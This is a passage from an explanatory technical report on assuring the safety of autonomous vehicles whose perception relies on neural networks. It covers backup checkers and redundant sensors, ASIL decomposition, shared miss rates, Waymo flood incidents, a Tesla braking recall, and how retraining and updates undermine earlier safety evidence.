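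Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. When it resumed rides in San Antonio in September, it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the service there was open to everyone by 14 October.

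A storm in San Francisco on 18 November tested the new arrangements. Based on the forecast, Waymo reduced its fleet hours ahead, and it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Infobae cites the mayor as saying that at least five cars still stopped on flooded streets. Waymo's staff needed half an hour to move one of them to the right-hand lane by remote control. Waymo suspended service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before more storms arrived.

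These events show that warnings and weather triggers can come too late, and that the cars could still get stuck after the software updates. They do not prove that the recall remedy failed, because the recall concerns higher-speed roads and the cars in San Francisco appear to have stopped on city streets. Also, nobody outside Waymo knows how many flooded roads its cars recognised and avoided, and a company that provides over half a million trips a week will have some cars out in almost any storm. Suspending the service works when a storm is forecast, but people have to decide to do it before the cars reach the water.

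NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether a remedy worked. On 9 November it opened one into Waymo's software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported violations had happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator does not appear to have opened one on the floods. The most useful evidence for such a query would be a log of every flooded road the cars met, with the depth of the water, the distance at which the car detected it, and where the car stopped.

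## How much can checks and backup systems around the model take over?

A detector can miss a child on a dry street at dusk. A domain monitor would not intervene, because these conditions are well inside the operating domain. If a team cannot prove that such misses are rare enough, it can add a simpler system that prevents the accident when the detector fails. The team then has less to prove about the detector.

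A backup radar, like the one in the earlier derivation of the miss rate, reduces what the team has to prove about the detector. If the car encounters a pedestrian once every 100 hours and one in ten unbraked collisions is fatal, a detector with no backup may miss only 1 pedestrian in 100,000. A radar that catches nine in ten of the misses relaxes the limit to 1 in 10,000, and one that catches 99 in 100 relaxes it to 1 in 1,000. The number of test encounters needed without a miss falls from 300,000 to 30,000 and then to 3,000. However, the team also has to prove how often the radar catches pedestrians that the camera missed.

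Aircraft designers used this idea before anyone put neural networks in cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

### Three ways to back up the model

The smallest addition is a conventional checker that can veto the model's plan. Several times a second, the model proposes a path and a speed. The checker takes a list of nearby objects and calculates whether the car could still stop in time if it followed the plan. Suppose a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead and the plan is to continue at 50 km/h for another second. That would leave 11 metres, but the car needs about 19 to stop, so the checker rejects the plan and brakes. An assessor can review this arithmetic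 line by line. The weak point is the list of objects, which usually comes from the car's ordinary perception software, and the checker will approve the plan if the pedestrian is missing from that list.

A second perception channel addresses that weakness by using different sensors or methods. It can be simpler than the first because it doesn't have to classify what it finds. To brake in time, the car only has to detect that something solid is in the way. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, point out that typical detection networks detect and classify objects jointly, so confusion about the class can cause them to miss an object.

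The effect of a second channel depends on how the car combines the two. If either one can trigger the brakes, the car misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for false alarms from either. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, brakes only if the radar, the detector and the anomaly check all agree, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. With three channels, the car can brake when any two agree, which reduces both kinds of error if the channels fail independently.

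The largest addition is a complete conventional driving stack that runs beside an end-to-end model. NVIDIA shows this design in a May 2025 diagram of its Halos system. Sensor data go to both the end-to-end model and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. The car's controls then receive either a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the modular stack.

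The hard part is deciding when to switch. An older scheme called Simplex, which Jackson and colleagues describe, defines a recovery region, the set of situations from which the conservative controller can still keep the vehicle safe. The switch has to happen before the vehicle leaves that region. For the car at 50 km/h, a fallback plan that is ready only when the child is 10 metres away is too late. NVIDIA's diagram has boxes for anomalies, uncertainty and safety guardrails but does not give the rule for switching.

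### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

ISO 26262 lets developers count a backup towards a safety requirement through ASIL decomposition, in which two channels that each fulfil the requirement may each have a lower ASIL than the requirement. QM ("quality management") means ordinary good development practice with no ASIL.

| Requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
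| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Splitting an ASIL D requirement into D and QM lets developers assign QM to the learned detector and ASIL D to a conventional braking channel, so nobody has to argue that a neural network meets the strictest level. The standard allows this only if each channel fulfils the safety requirement by itself. If the requirement is to brake for pedestrians, the conventional channel has to find pedestrians without help from the detector.

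The channels must also be sufficiently independent, so that no single cause disables both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Developers show this with a dependent failure analysis, which NVIDIA lists among its methods. They examine everything the channels share, such as the power supply, memory, clock, compiler and sensor mounts, and explain why a fault there would not disable both channels. Two copies of the same software are not sufficiently independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Decomposition also does not change the limits on random hardware failures for the braking function as a whole.

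ASIL decomposition covers only faults, even when it is done perfectly. A camera and a radar that both work as designed can still miss the same child. That hazard falls under ISO 21448, which has no table for combining ASIL ratings, so the team needs miss rates instead.

### One in a million or one in 20,000

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. In a million encounters, the camera misses 1,000 pedestrians. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, the radar also misses 1 of those 1,000, so the joint miss rate is one in a million.

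Now suppose the radar misses 5% of the people whom the camera misses. That makes 50 people in a million, or 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times as many. The general formula is

joint miss rate = p₁ · s

where p₁ is the camera's miss rate and s is the share of its misses that the radar also misses. In this example the statistical correlation between the two channels' misses is only about 0.05, which many researchers would dismiss as close to nothing.

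The channels can fail together even without a common component if the same encounters are difficult for both. Suppose 10% of encounters happen in heavy rain, and each channel misses 91 pedestrians in 10,000 in heavy rain and 1 in 10,000 in other weather. Each channel then has an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the rate at which both miss the same pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.0091² + 0.9 × 0.0001², or about 1 in 120,000. That is about eight times the 1 in 1,000,000 a team would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

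Redundancy also saves less testing than it seems to. Showing directly that the camera and radar both miss the same person less than once in a million encounters takes about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. Showing that each sensor misses at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, but multiplying the two rates assumes that the misses are independent. To show from data that the radar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses, the team needs about 3,000 camera misses, and the radar must catch all of them. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting those misses takes about 3 million encounters, as many as the direct test. The team can keep some of the saving only if other evidence, such as the physics of the sensors, supports independence.

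### Evidence that channels fail together

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) also concludes that redundancy helps with testing only if the correlation between errors is extremely low. In its experiments, simple neural networks that processed data from the same sensor generally did not meet this condition. A second network trained on the same camera images is therefore a poor backup. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not directly apply to a camera paired with a radar or lidar, but it warns against assuming that errors are independent there too.

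Using different types of sensors helps against some causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in outward-looking sensors, gives the example of a camera blinded by the sun while the radar still measures distances correctly. It also lists causes that this doesn't protect against. Software can freeze or delay the sensor data before the car combines it. Bad weather can coincide with a worn or shifted sensor, and the combined symptoms may look like ordinary clutter, so checks designed for single faults miss them. The paper describes how such failures arise, which is useful for a dependent failure analysis, but not how often they occur.

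An assessor could measure it with the method used in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026). A camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector process the same recordings separately, and each labelled object is then recorded as found by both, only the camera, only the lidar, or neither. Suppose the results for 100,000 pedestrians are as follows (the numbers are invented).

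| | Lidar finds the pedestrian | Lidar misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera finds the pedestrian** | 98,900 | 500 |
| **Camera misses the pedestrian** | 550 | 50 |

The camera misses 600 and the lidar 550. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 3 of the same people, but they miss 50. An assessor should look at those 50 individually. Many will probably be far away or half hidden, because distance reduces both the laser points and the pixels on a person. The true number missed by both may be higher, since annotators work from the same camera and lidar data and may not have labelled a person who hardly appears in either.

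### Does a checker have to perceive the world too?

The main objection to all these designs is that the backup has to detect what is on the road. If it uses a neural network, the assessor has a second model to certify, but with a much cruder method it will miss people or brake unnecessarily.

Jackson and colleagues make this objection precise with three properties. A monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it does not interfere with safe plans) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot have all three. A lidar monitor that brakes when 10% of its laser points come back from close by will not brake for a motorcycle that fills 5% of the view. At a threshold of 1%, falling snow could stop the car on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles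 would solve the problem, but it may be too complex to verify.

Their answer is that checking a claim can be much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long time, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. In certified control, the car's main software has to prove to a small monitor that the road is clear:

1. The main software removes the snowflakes from the lidar data and selects points that show a clear lane. It may use any method for this, including a neural network.
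2. It sends these points to the monitor together with the proposed action. The lidar unit signs its readings electronically, so the main software can leave points out but cannot invent any.
3. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large.

A laser beam that returns from 40 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path over that distance. If enough beams across the lane return from beyond the stopping distance, nothing wider and taller than the gaps between them can be in the lane within that distance. If the main software misclassifies a child as snow and deletes the laser points that hit her, the area shown to be clear has a child-sized hole in it, and the monitor rejects the plan without having to identify what was there.

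Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate and the car could continue. They then altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor did not let the car proceed. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would fail on a road.

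The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio is a poor measure of the coding work the researchers saved. It is more relevant to verification, because if the monitor filtered the snow itself, the proof would need to cover such libraries. The researchers proved the 32 lines correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 laser points.

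They proved something narrower than "the car will not hit a child". The certificate covers only objects that exceed the gaps in both width and height, so the monitor can miss a thin pole. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A certificate describes the lane at only one moment. While the child is standing between the parked cars, the lane is clear and the monitor correctly accepts the plan. If she then steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no checker can stop it in time. Preventing that collision requires a rule that the car drive slowly past places where a child could appear.

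The method also relies on lidar, because a laser return is direct evidence of a clear line, whereas a camera pixel has to be interpreted first. Jackson and colleagues also designed certificates for finding lane markings with a camera, but had not formally verified them. They consider end-to-end models a poor fit because such a model produces no logical argument for its plan. That may be too pessimistic for obstacles, since separate software could select the laser points along whatever path the model proposes.

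### A lidar safety layer beside Baidu's Apollo

Bansal and colleagues accept that the backup has to do some perception and try to keep it simple enough to analyse. Their safety layer groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry alone, without learning. It then compares these obstacles with the objects found by Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

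The advantage of a geometric method is that the researchers can calculate when it is certain to work. For the lidar they simulated, the method always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

provided that the obstacle is wide enough and the laser beams reach it and return normally. The researchers use a height of 0.75 metres for the rear of a car, which gives a guaranteed detection distance of 21 metres. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a reaction time of a hundredth of a second and a safety margin of 10 centimetres, the car can stop within that distance from 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h.

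The same formula also applies to pedestrians. For a child 1.2 metres tall, the guaranteed distance is 33 metres. For someone lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, it is only 9 metres, and the safe speed drops to about 41 km/h. These limits follow from the sensor's geometry and do not depend on a test set, and there are no comparable limits for a neural network.

The researchers tested the design in a simulator with a stationary car in the lane, running each combination of eight starting speeds and ten distances ten times. In one set of runs, they made the safety layer behave as if Apollo had missed the obstacle. At speeds up to 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best that braking can achieve. Above that speed, the car sometimes stopped in time, but this was not guaranteed.

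The calculation uses a reaction time of only 10 milliseconds, but in the paper's own measurements, detecting obstacles took up to 38 milliseconds and handling the fault up to 10 more. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s. More seriously, both layers ran on the same machine, so the experiment did not test whether a crash or overload in Apollo could disable the safety layer. The scenario also contained no pedestrians.

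Fog and haze weaken the guarantee because they absorb and scatter the laser light. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues would reduce the maximum speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. In dense fog, a limit of 64 km/h would become about 6 km/h, roughly walking pace.

### What needless braking costs

Both research groups acknowledge that their backups will sometimes brake for no reason. In certified control, this can happen when a bug in the main software makes the certificate invalid even though the road is clear. Bansal and colleagues classify false alarms as a loss of performance that is not critical to safety. In their simulations, unnecessary early braking even helped, because it gave the car more room to stop. But when other vehicles are following, needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the safety calculation should include it.

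Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the vehicle encounters a pedestrian every 100 hours, and one in ten of the resulting unbraked collisions is fatal. Without a backup, the detector's misses would cause 10 deaths in 100 million hours. A checker that catches nine in ten of the misses would prevent 9 of those deaths. Suppose the checker also brakes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one needless stop in 100,000 kills someone. Over 100 million hours, it would cause 100,000 needless stops and 1 death, so it would still be well worth having. If it braked needlessly once every 100 hours, it would cause 10 deaths, more than the 9 it prevents.

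These numbers are invented, but as with domain monitors, false alarms will usually far outnumber real ones. In this example, the detector needs the checker to step in once in a million hours, so even one needless stop per 1,000 hours means 1,000 needless stops for every necessary one. Here too, the assessor has to see both rates measured at the same setting.

Gentler braking makes a false veto less dangerous, but it roughly doubles the stopping distance, so the checker has to decide earlier and on weaker evidence. The checker could also leave the final decision to the model. Bansal and colleagues do this in part. Their safety layer releases the brakes once Apollo has detected the obstacle, even if its planned path then hits it. They give the example of a deer, where swerving could cause a worse crash with another vehicle. This avoids some harmful vetoes but does not help when the model detects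 a child and plans badly.

### What is on the road in 2026

The simplest backup is automatic emergency braking. Jackson and colleagues noted in 2021 that many cars already have a version that uses radar, although it may brake too late to avoid a collision entirely. In June 2026, NVIDIA described rule-based emergency braking as one of the guardrails that developers can combine with end-to-end models.

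A parallel driving stack is in production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA's head of automotive, Kani, describes an end-to-end system paired with a "parallel classical safety stack". NVIDIA's product page calls the classical stack a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" but doesn't name the certificate or an ASIL. The classical stack therefore does its own perception, and Jackson and colleagues thought this arrangement could not be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. NVIDIA's public descriptions include nothing like the certificates Jackson and colleagues describe.

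The "classical" fallback stack probably contains neural networks too. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the perception module in its driving software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing, and the software runs more than 20 networks at once. If the fallback stack uses some of them, an assessor has to certify learned models in both stacks and check whether they were trained on the same recordings and labels.

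The two stacks also appear to share hardware. Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever* reports that the CLA's 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors all feed one central NVIDIA processing unit. Kani says the car's design includes hardware redundancy but doesn't say which parts are duplicated. By November 2026, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* was describing its driving model as paired with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA does not appear to have published the dependent failure analysis or the shared miss rate that would show how independent the checks are.

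The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but that award also covers crash protection and doesn't show how much the second stack contributed. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (October 2026) describes a ride with the Mercedes system that uses this software. The system handled delivery bikes and roadworks, but made one right turn so quickly that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around the car. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and an outsider cannot tell whether the safety stack checked the turn and allowed it or did not check it.

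For now, the CLA's driver is another backup and must supervise the system at all times. The system went on sale first in China and North America, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to get early access at the end of 2026. The planned driverless S-Class will have no supervising driver. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) lists redundant computers and lidar in addition to the parallel stacks, and these would remove some of the shared causes of failure. The S-Class is one of several European projects on NVIDIA's platform, and none of them was running as a full commercial service in October, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

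## Do separate certificates add up to a safe vehicle, and do they survive an update?

Three assessors could each approve one layer of the pedestrian detector, and the car could still hit a pedestrian. Each certificate holds only under certain conditions, and people working on a different layer often have to meet them. An update can also break those conditions after all three assessors have signed.

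### What each certificate assumes

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the safety requirement for a learned component as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings, M(i) is the component's output, and G is the guarantee, for example that the detector reports a pedestrian who is there. Nobody can prove that the guarantee holds for every input, so Burton replaces it with a minimum probability that it holds. That probability covers only inputs that satisfy the assumptions. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 under the assumptions, but the assumptions fail in 1% of encounters. The contract allows the detector to miss every pedestrian in that 1%, so the overall miss rate could be about 1 in 100.

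Burton says separate arguments must show that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but he does not develop those arguments. He also leaves faults in the chip and its software to ISO 26262. For the pedestrian detector, somebody has to supply the missing arguments for at least five assumptions (the figures are invented).

| Assumption | Evidence that relies on it | Who has to fulfil it | Possible result if it fails |
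|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the road | Data audit and model tests | Carmaker | Wrong distance estimates |
| Each pixel lists red, green and blue in that order | Model tests | Programmers of the camera driver | The network receives false colours |
| A result arrives within 100 milliseconds | Braking calculation | Compute team, with all other programs running | The car brakes too late |
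| 8-bit numbers are precise enough | Compute certificate | Model team, by testing the converted network | Scores drop below the threshold |
| The car stays in one city and in moderate rain | Data audit and model tests | Developers of the domain monitor | Unknown miss rate |

A wrong camera height is enough to cause a collision while all three certificates remain valid. Suppose a carmaker installs the detector in a sports car whose camera is only 1.0 metre above the road. On a flat road, software can estimate a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon her feet appear in the image. The estimate is proportional to the camera height the software assumes:

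estimated distance = true distance × assumed height / actual height

If the software assumes 1.35 metres, a child 20 metres away appears to be 27 metres away. A car that brakes at an estimated distance of 21 metres starts to react when she is actually 15.6 metres away. At 50 km/h it needs about 19 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 27 km/h. The chip calculated correctly, the training images came from the specified camera height, and the detector found the child.

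*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) found that trained driving agents performed worse in simulated cars they had not been trained on. Such comparisons need care, because the test setup can also affect the results. The paper also found that an agent that was not a trained model drove slightly better in a BMW than in a Lincoln, because some tests began with the car already committing an infraction, and the smaller BMW did so less often.

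### Certify the parts or the whole car?

Separate certificates let assessors specialise. A laboratory that knows how chips fail under a particle beam needs no experience with labelling guides. A chipmaker can also pay for one assessment and sell the chip to many carmakers. When something goes wrong, engineers can look for the cause one layer at a time.

Of the approaches discussed so far, AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues) comes closest to this position, because it produces a separate safety case for the learned component. However, its first and last stages deal with the whole car.

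Certifying parts separately could also reduce the work of reassessing a vehicle after an update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an update that keeps its interface contract may need only local reassessment, while a change to the interface may invalidate several downstream claims. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS offers a service based on this idea. Its *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* describes modular safety cases that companies connect through formal "assurance contracts" and reuse across a product line.

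Researchers have also tried to calculate the safety of a whole system from measurements of its parts. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the perception network with a table of how likely the network is to give each possible output in each state of the system. For a car, the table might contain the detector's miss rate at each distance, and the calculation would give the chance that the car fails to stop. The paper's own example is an aircraft that uses a Boeing network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The network performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a single table for all lighting would be misleading.

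Philip Koopman takes the other side. He led the writing of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. According to the National Academies' report, UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers all aspects of the autonomous system, from design decisions to testing. The safety case's top claim concerns the finished product on the road, so component certificates alone cannot complete the argument. Koopman makes a similar point about averages with his example of the pedestrians in high-visibility vests, since the harm depends on who is on the road.

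The National Academies' report adds that a safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the whole system, which the supplier of one part rarely has. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) argues that more sensors, interfaces and software bring more hidden dependencies and unexpected interactions, which conventional tests cannot fully uncover. The paper also criticises methods that protect one layer without considering the others, but mainly because they use too much power, chip area and time. That is a good reason to design the layers together, but weaker evidence that separately certified layers are unsafe.

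Both sides agree that an assessor cannot show a vehicle is safe just by adding up certificates for its parts. UL 4600 needs evidence about components, AMLAS starts from the hazards of a vehicle, and Burton's contract is useless unless somebody checks its assumptions. The two sides still disagree about how much anyone can establish about a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into.

The answer probably depends on the interface between components. A message such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" has a meaning that both the detector team and the braking team can check. Inside an end-to-end model, one part may pass another a few hundred numbers that no specification defines, so an assessor has nothing to check them against.

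### A Tesla recall with its cause between two chips

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars that could brake for no reason. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent out a software update late on 23 October that broke the communication between two chips when the car woke from a standby mode in which one chip sleeps. The video networks on that chip then ran less consistently than expected. This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles present, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking.

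The report does not explain how irregular running leads to a negative velocity, but one possibility is that the software assumes a fixed time between frames. Suppose the car drives at 13.9 metres per second behind another car doing 8.9, so the gap shrinks by 0.5 metres every 0.1 seconds. If 0.4 seconds pass between two frames, the gap shrinks by 2 metres. Software that still divides by 0.1 seconds calculates a closing speed of 20 metres per second, which would mean the car in front is reversing towards it at about 6 metres per second.

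Testing each chip separately or running the networks on recorded video at a steady rate would probably not have revealed the fault. It appeared only after a particular sequence of events in a complete car. The fix restored communication between the chips, and the report mentions no change to the networks.

The harm came through an assumption that the networks run at regular intervals, which a model tester would take for granted and the compute team had to fulfil. That is a problem for separate certification, even though a defender could fairly reply that the fault was an ordinary software mistake in the compute layer and that Tesla found the cause within a day of the first complaints.

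Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The update had disrupted collision warnings and emergency braking, and Tesla's first response included temporarily switching both off on affected cars. Tesla released the corrected software on Monday morning, and by Friday all but 17 of the cars had that version or a later one.

### Which evidence does a change affect?

A manufacturer cannot avoid this problem by leaving the software unchanged. The National Academies' report describes continual retraining as a requirement for systems that operate in an open world, because new kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing. The table shows the effects of three changes to the car with the pedestrian detector.

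| Evidence | New chip | New labelling tool | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure rates | Renew | Stands | Stands, unless it counts some faults as harmless because of the old network |
| Compiler and inference library | Renew for the new chip | Stands | Stands if the network uses the same operations |
| Worst-case timing | Renew | Stands | Stands if the network's structure is the same, apart from steps that depend on its output |
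| Data audit | Stands | Renew for labels made with the tool | Renew for added data |
| Miss rate in each slice | Rerun on the new chip | Recalculate if test labels change | Renew |
| Input monitor's error rates | Rerun on the new chip | Recalculate if test labels change | Renew if it uses the detector's output |
| Misses shared with the radar | Rerun the camera's part | Recalculate if test labels change | Renew |

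When the chip changes, the team keeps its images and labels but has to test the newly converted network on them and repeat most of the hardware work.

A new labelling tool by itself changes nothing in cars already on the road. But if the team uses it to relabel the test set, the measured miss rate can change even if the detector is the same, because the tool may find pedestrians that earlier annotators overlooked. The team should therefore score the old and new versions of the detector against the same labels, or it could mistake better labelling for a worse detector.

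Retraining makes most of the evidence about the model out of date, though most of the evidence about the compute still holds. This is a problem because developers change the weights more readily than any other part.

To apply such a table to a real car, the team has to know which claim depends on which evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening the affected safety goals after each change and giving each one an estimated cost and a plan for a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. This can take considerable bookkeeping, since an assurance case may have over 150 subcases according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which uses the driving software of the British company Wayve as its case study. Its procedure for updates is to analyse the change's impact, then test again and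 revise the argument.

### How retraining undoes earlier results

A retrained network can score better overall and still fail on images that the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for such a case and defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured the rate of negative flips on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one model on some of the classes, then a new one on all of them. On the original classes, the error rate rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images were negative flips.

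In a second comparison, the new model was better than the old one, with an error rate of 22.32% on the original classes. It corrected the old model's mistakes on 9.37% of the images but misclassified 6.14% that the old model had classified correctly. These flips made up more than a quarter of the new model's errors.

This happens because all classes share the same weights. Training the model to recognise children at dusk also shifts the scores of every other image, so answers that were only just correct can become wrong. Ricci and colleagues measure how close an answer is to changing by its margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other. Adding classes tends to shrink the margins. If a carmaker adds a separate class for electric scooter riders, the detector could miss some pedestrians it used to find.

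Ricci and colleagues' training method, which is designed to preserve the old margins, cut the flip rate in the first comparison from 9.15% to about 6%, leaving about two thirds of the flips. The mechanism should carry over to a detector reliable enough for braking, but the percentages won't, because photograph classifiers have much higher error rates.

For a good detector, the number of flips will be small and hard to interpret. Suppose a new version finds 12 pedestrians that the old one missed in a test set of 30,000, but misses 5 that the old one found. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur 7% of the time, so the result does not show with 95% confidence that the new version is better. The team also has to check which 5 pedestrians the new version missed, because they may all be children.

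Retraining can also make driving much worse. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers retrained a driving model, AutoVLA, in open loop. In simulated drives through the target scenarios, its pedestrian collision rate rose from 35.6% to 74.9%, and its share of safe passages fell from 59.5% to 22.7%.

The results for LAW, a second model in that study, show why a collision rate alone can mislead. Before retraining, LAW hit no pedestrians but completed no scenario safely, because it hardly moved. After closed-loop retraining, it hit pedestrians in 1.8% of scenarios but completed some others safely. A regression test that checked only for more collisions would have rejected the retrained model.

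Average scores can hide an increase in failures. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, to drive in reconstructed real scenes. Of the variants compared, the one trained longer on recorded drives predicted a path closest to the human one. Its average driving score did not change by a statistically clear amount, but 18 more scenes scored zero because of a failure that was the car's fault.

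### A new perception module with the old planner

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against certifying the parts of an end-to-end model separately. The system it studies has a perception module, which turns camera and lidar data into a compact list of numbers, and a driving policy that acts on those numbers. The researchers retrained the perception module with the same structure, sensors and data, changing only the random starting weights.

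The new module was almost as good as the old one when tested by itself. Its maps of the surroundings scored 0.586 for overlap with the true maps, and the old module's scored 0.593. But when the researchers connected the new module to the unchanged policy, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100, and the car completed 54% of its route on average. When they also changed the set of cameras, the score fell to 15.31.

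The two modules had learned similar information but encoded it in different numbers, as if a supplier had reordered the columns of a spreadsheet but left the headings in place. The new perception module would pass its test, and the policy had already passed its own, yet the combination could barely drive.

A small translation layer between the modules recovered most of the lost driving performance. In the simplest case, it restored the driving score to 98.51. After the change of cameras, it raised the score to 91.19 in about an hour, whereas retraining the policy took 22 hours and reached 97.56. The layer saves computing time, but an assessor still has to test the assembled system, because 91.19 is noticeably below 98.58 and the layer is itself a new learned component.

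The experiment used one kind of simulated scenario, a right turn into dense traffic, and a policy that the researchers describe as particularly sensitive to such changes, so other systems may be less affected. A detector that outputs labelled boxes avoids this particular failure because the meaning of "pedestrian" does not depend on the random initialization.

### Rerunning old tests and releasing in stages

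Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. With conventional code, engineers save time by repeating only the tests that involve the changed lines. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that this shortcut assumes changes have local effects, which is not true in autonomous systems. After retraining, almost every weight may have changed, so no image test is safe to skip.

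Known failures need their own tests. If the old detector missed a child beside a white van, replaying that recording shows only whether the new version handles that scene. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure found in simulation into a family of related scenarios with the same root cause. In the van example, engineers might vary the van's colour, the child's distance from it and the light. Rerunning the family after an update shows whether the cause has disappeared, weakened or survived. Because developers will study these scenarios, the results cannot be independent evidence of the miss rate. To estimate that rate, the assessor still needs a hidden test set, which will need replacing sooner if updates are frequent.

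A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. The manufacturer sends the update to a small part of the fleet, watches for problems, and then releases it more widely. Tesla's faulty update went only to cars in an early-access programme, and the company could cancel it on cars that had not yet installed it.

This works best for frequent faults. False braking produced complaints by the next morning, but missed pedestrians would take much longer to show up. At the rates in the earlier examples, the detector misses a pedestrian once in a million hours. If 11,704 cars each drove an hour a day, they would take about 85 days to drive a million hours. If the update made misses ten times as common, the first would still take about nine days on average, and the radar might prevent the crash that would have revealed it.

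Statistics can help decide how large each stage should be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues. It limits each stage according to a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will get through it without a failure. A simpler calculation illustrates the idea. If all failure rates seem equally likely at first, the chance of m more hours without a failure after n failure-free hours is

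(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 30,000 failure-free hours, the chance of no failure is 91% over the next 3,000 hours but only 50% over the next 30,000. A fleet can grow faster after the same number of failure-free hours if the manufacturer has other good reasons to expect a low failure rate.

### How much do the old miles count?

If the driving evidence were discarded after every update, no one could demonstrate a low death rate, because the next update would arrive long before the cars had driven far enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of the earlier evidence. Bayesian inference combines a prior belief with observations. In the conservative form, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

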